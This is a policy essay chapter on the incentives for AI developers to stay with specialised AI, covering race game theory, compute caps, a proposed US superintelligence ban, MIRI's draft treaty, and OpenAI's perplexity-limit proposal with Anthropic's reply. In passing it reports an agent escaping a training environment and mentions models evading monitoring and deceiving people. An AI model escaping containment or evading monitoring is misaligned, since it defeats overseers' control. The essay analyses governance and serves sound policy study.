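Timing could also explain much of this. All three decisions came within a month, during very fast progress in general models, and ARIA's was an explicit response to that progress. If general models had stalled in 2025, Dalrymple might have gone ahead with the award, and his team might now be running a specialised system. A future slowdown could make such projects attractive again.

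Three cases can't establish how common the pattern is. Suppose only half of all bounded programmes eventually turn to general models. The chance that three programmes picked at random would all do so is

(1/2)^3 = 1/8

which is not especially small. These three weren't picked at random either. They are prominent because they are large or because their leaders made striking promises, whereas a hospital that has quietly used the same scan-reading program for five years doesn't make the news. The weather centre and Isomorphic are no more representative, since both are well known for specialised AI.

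The effect on risk is also smaller than the word "drift" suggests, because ARIA's £18 million would hardly have changed what the leading developers were building. ARIA's decision matters more for planning. A funder who wants a specialised system for safety reasons has to decide in advance whether it would still pay for one after a general model could do the same job. ARIA decided that it would not, before its specialised system existed.

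## Would rivals keep to bounded development, and what rules would it take?

ARIA gave up its specialised system without pressure from competitors. A company or government that builds only specialised AI also has to consider what its rivals will do. If a rival can gain by building general systems, a promise not to build them becomes harder to keep.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two companies each choose between building specialised systems and building a general one. The payoffs here are invented, and stand for billions of dollars of profit a year. If both companies stay bounded, they earn 3 each. If only one goes general, it takes many of its rival's customers and earns 4, while the rival earns 1. If both go general, they spend heavily to compete for the same customers and earn 2 each. One company's earnings are then:

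| | Rival stays bounded | Rival goes general |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays bounded | 3 | 1 |
| Company goes general | 4 | 2 |

The company earns more by going general whether the rival stays bounded (4 instead of 3) or goes general (2 instead of 1). The rival can reason the same way, so both go general and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had stayed bounded. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because a company that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

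Now suppose specialised products sell as well as general ones. A lone general developer no longer wins enough customers to pay for its larger model, and competition between the two products lowers prices, so it and its rival each earn 2.5. If the rival stays bounded, the company earns 3 by staying bounded and 2.5 by going general. If the rival goes general, the company earns 2.5 by staying bounded and 2 by going general. Staying bounded earns more whatever the rival does, so nobody needs a rule to enforce it. Developers of protein and weather models seem to be in roughly this position, while developers of software agents are closer to the first game.

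Suppose instead, as an intermediate case, that a lone general developer earns 2.8 and its rival 1.5. Each company then does best by matching the other, since it earns 3 rather than 2.8 when both stay bounded, and 2 rather than 1.5 when both pursue generality. In this trust dilemma, each company would willingly stay bounded if it were sure the other would too, so an inspector who could reassure them might be enough.

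The prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty as well. Going general always brings in 1 extra, so if a regulator catches a violation with probability q and imposes a fine F, the fine deters only if

q × F > 1

A fine of 6 is enough to deter violations if the regulator catches one in five. If it catches one in twenty, the fine has to exceed 20, which is five years of the profit that tempted the company.

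Companies can also deter each other by threatening to pursue generality as soon as a rival does. A company that switched first would then gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year, so a patient company would stay bounded. But the threat works only if rivals notice the switch quickly and can still catch up, which they couldn't do if the first general system gave its owner a permanent lead.

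### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race for a permanent lead, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI isn't safe, everyone suffers a disaster.

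A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. This is true whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't afford to be any safer than

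s = Δ/e

unless its lead is larger than e, in which case it can be completely safe. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead reduces that to 60%.

The paper's most surprising result is about information. If the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = μ/(ne)

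up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, that gives a safety level of 0.5. If the same two teams can see each other's capability, the average lead is one third, and so is the average level of safety. Knowing more about each other has raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The formula also shows the effect of extra competitors. With five teams in the dark instead of two, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

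These teams choose how careful to be, while the developers in the first game choose what kind of system to build. The model still applies loosely, since giving up general AI is an extreme way of accepting a slower pace. Its assumption of a single prize is more questionable, because today's leading developers sell similar products at the same time and none has won a permanent lead. If winning is less final than the model assumes, developers are under less pressure to cut safety.

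Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues simulate a population of developers who copy whichever strategies do well. When someone can reach supremacy quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, and regulation can help. When the race is long, there is time for setbacks and penalties to hurt reckless developers, and in some long races regulation would do harm by discouraging useful risks. A regulator therefore has to know roughly how long the race will last, which is one of the things people disagree about most.

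Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply similar reasoning to states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). A government would race for superintelligence if it expected a decisive military advantage. But a rival who expected the same thing would have reason to attack or sabotage the project before it finished, and a rushed project would be more likely to lose control of its system. They conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, where cooperation is possible if each side can verify what the other is doing. This conclusion depends on leaders believing that they could lose control, because a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

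### Are the United States and China in the same race?

American leaders describe AI development as a race with China. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Aguirre thinks governments talk in public about economic and scientific leadership but privately see AGI as a possible military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons.

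China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan that its State Council published in August 2025, is about putting AI to use in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its best-known targets are for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that mainly wanted to reach AGI first would probably have chosen other targets.

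But a plan for applications doesn't require specialised systems. The agents AI Plus promotes mostly run on general language models, and the plan also calls for better foundation models. Like the Genesis Mission, it sets goals for what people should do with AI but doesn't limit how general the AI may be.

There is also direct evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English versions often translate this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal. Company leaders have been clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company is aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence.

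On this evidence, some Chinese companies are racing to build AGI, while the state has mostly asked for applications of AI. No public document shows a government crash programme with a deadline for AGI. A secret one is possible. American export controls on advanced chips would limit what it could do, but those limits wouldn't show what Beijing wants. China's government also has enough influence over its companies to change their priorities quickly. A negotiator therefore shouldn't assume that China has already chosen bounded AI, but American officials who describe a race between two governments are claiming more than is publicly known.

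Overestimating a rival can itself be dangerous. Han and colleagues point out that people who believe they are in a race may start to behave as if they were, which makes the race real. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic, which hopes its example will draw competitors into a "race to the top" on safety, also pushes them to race toward superintelligence by building ever stronger models.

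Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that China is a reason for concern but doesn't accept that it rules out restraint. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States can slow China in other ways and has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills for this purpose, including one on the security of AI chips. In terms of the 2013 model, he is proposing to widen the lead and use it to improve safety. This works only if the leader does use its lead that way, and if American companies aren't also racing one another.

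Aguirre doubts that winning an AGI race would help either country. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a web version of one of his chapters, describes the race as a contest over which of them superintelligence will "get" first. He would prefer an Apollo-scale American programme to build secure, controllable systems, with security mechanisms in chips and software that engineers can prove correct. That would be a bounded mission, and a country could benefit from it even if its rival didn't join in.

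### Three ways of drawing the line

A rule that limits developers to specialised AI must specify which systems it forbids, and someone must be able to check compliance. Aguirre's proposal, a draft treaty and a US bill each handle this differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published the draft treaty in 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in Congress in September 2026.

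| Proposal | Forbidden | Permitted | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Training or running AI above fixed limits on computation | Smaller systems, with lighter duties for more limited ones | Regulators, with the help of security features in AI chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training that uses more than 10^24 operations, and research that leads toward superintelligence | Smaller training runs, with monitoring above 10^22 operations | A joint body of the member states, which would track AI chips |
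| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and any system with one of six "precursor" traits | Other systems, though the most advanced would need approval | A new US Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Limits on computation are the easiest of these to check. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the limits through the existing supply chain, partly with hardware locks like those in modern phones. MIRI's draft also relies on the chips, requiring members to register any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which would include many university laboratories.

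However, computation measures a model's size and is a poor measure of its generality. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so MIRI's draft would permit it under monitoring. ESM3, a 2024 model that only works with proteins, took just over 10^24, so the same limit would forbid it unless the members made an exception. AlphaFold is far below the limit. A cap would therefore not affect most of today's specialised systems, but mainly because they are small.

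The limit also has to keep falling as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the company's most capable, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap of 10^26 would have stopped few of that year's Claude models. MIRI's cap is a hundred times lower, but its drafters admit that new methods could weaken it, so they would also ban some research. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

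Developers can also shift their computation to a stage that the rule doesn't count. Modern language models are mainly trained in two stages. Pretraining teaches them to predict a huge amount of text, and reinforcement learning rewards them for good results on practice tasks. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that the same amount of computation produces different amounts of capability depending on the training method. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws written around pretraining would miss models that improve by reasoning for longer when they answer. Aguirre's cap on running AI, as well as training it, would partly address this. It could also restrain a large network of small agents that each comply with a limit on training.

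Aguirre's other rules depend on what a system can do. Developers would face strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. A developer whose system lacked one of the three properties could qualify for a "safe harbour" from this liability. Tools with some autonomy would need a guarantee that their actions will stay within limits, stated as a probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

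In the first game, strict liability works like the fine. A company will stay bounded if liability adds more than 1 to its expected cost of going general. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent against the worst disasters, which matter most here. Courts would also have to decide when a system's generality is "high", and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei, who wants to keep existing liability but doesn't think it is enough without regulation. Amodei's version would depend on fault, so it would be milder than Aguirre's.

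Sanders and Casar try to name the dangerous abilities directly in their American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to match human performance that broadly. Advanced AI development would pause until a new department had written its rules, and developers would then have to submit plans before starting work. Breaking the ban could bring up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to exist.

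The bill's "precursor" traits would probably affect developers sooner than its definition of superintelligence. Nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, which include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to deceive people, to modify its own functions, and to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves say current models can already hack computers and automate AI research. If so, the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use. The sponsors might not mind, since they want to stop companies from going further, but outlawing current models is a much bigger step than banning a future superintelligence.

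Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he mentioned medical breakthroughs as something to look forward to, according to Roll Call. The traits don't neatly separate specialised systems from general ones, though. A drug-discovery program that can propose nerve agents might count as helping to design chemical weapons, even though it can do nothing outside chemistry. A narrow program that speeds up the design of AI chips might count as accelerating AI research. Covering such programs may be an advantage of the bill, given how dangerous narrow tools can be in the wrong domain. But many medical products also run on general models, and a ban on those models would remove those products too.

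*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Some in the industry object to any American pause without an international agreement. Their worry follows from the first game, because a national law fines only one of the two players. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls against countries that don't join. MIRI's draft starts with the agreement instead, and the draft acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

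### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, which would let companies keep building general AI but stop them at agreed points. The limit would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2, for example, means the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

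Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a language model's intelligence comes from learning to predict its training data. He therefore wants companies to compare their models by how well they do this. He proposes that developers commit not to pass a certain score until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning that models write as they work.

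Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that this logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Models would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's range at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves very little time to negotiate a limit within that range.

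OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a broader proposal on 30 November. Limits on how far AI may exceed people could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, Altman and Brockman argue. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause was costly. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

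This limit falls short of a commitment to bounded development, but it would treat many specialised systems differently from general ones. Protein and weather models don't predict text, so it wouldn't affect them. It might affect a model that only writes software, because OpenAI's published scores come from a sample of its own code, and a model specialised in code could score very well on that while knowing little else.

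Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He values pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, as a research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技 (2026) sets these out in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*.

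First, the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined score for capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing their training to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity on any test containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch a trick like this but might struggle with subtler ones.

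Even honest companies could get scores that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, and each smaller piece is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

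Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of task environments, and it has evidence that flaws in some of those environments contributed to recent incidents. This is also a problem for bounded missions, which supply the clearly scored tasks that reinforcement learning needs. A limit on pretraining might therefore encourage companies to train general models on many more missions.

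He suggests tracking three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that monitoring and the automation of research deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. Pachocki had already listed neglect of later training as a problem with his proposal, and he asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than their exchange might suggest.

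Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable outsider judges compliance. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Those methods could produce a sudden jump in capability if the limit ended or a company broke it, so they would also limit research on training methods. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. If so, a limit on perplexity alone would come too late.

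A limit on perplexity does have one clear advantage over a cap on computation, in that it accounts for efficiency gains that improve pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

The exchange also gave each company a clearer view of its rival, a drawback Pachocki acknowledged when he published OpenAI's scores. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, two teams in a close race take more risks when they can see each other's capability, so publishing the figures without agreeing on a limit could lead the companies to take more risks. Once they had agreed on a limit, enforcing it would require the same figures.

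### Whether competitors may agree

A private agreement on limits could break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. A promise not to sell a better product than one's rivals may look like such an agreement. Customers might even sue companies whose leaders had only spoken publicly in favour of slower development, claiming that the statements amounted to an illegal agreement.

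Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, because each company may have reached the same opinion by itself. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. A formal pact with a perplexity limit would be much easier to challenge in court, and good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden its engineers to bid against each other on price. The society said cheap work would endanger the public, but the court held that it couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

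Companies can lawfully do a good deal without a pact. They can often develop shared tests, and each can set and announce its own limit. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could adopt individually. That would be legally safer than a mutual promise but weaker, since a company that can drop its limit at any time faces the same incentives as in the first game.

The government could exempt safety talks from antitrust law, or regulators could issue guidance without changing the law. Guidance could clarify which tests and data companies may share, but it would probably not protect an agreement to hold back products.

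A law that set the limit would avoid this problem, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other. It could also specify an inspector and a penalty, which Altman and Brockman left out.
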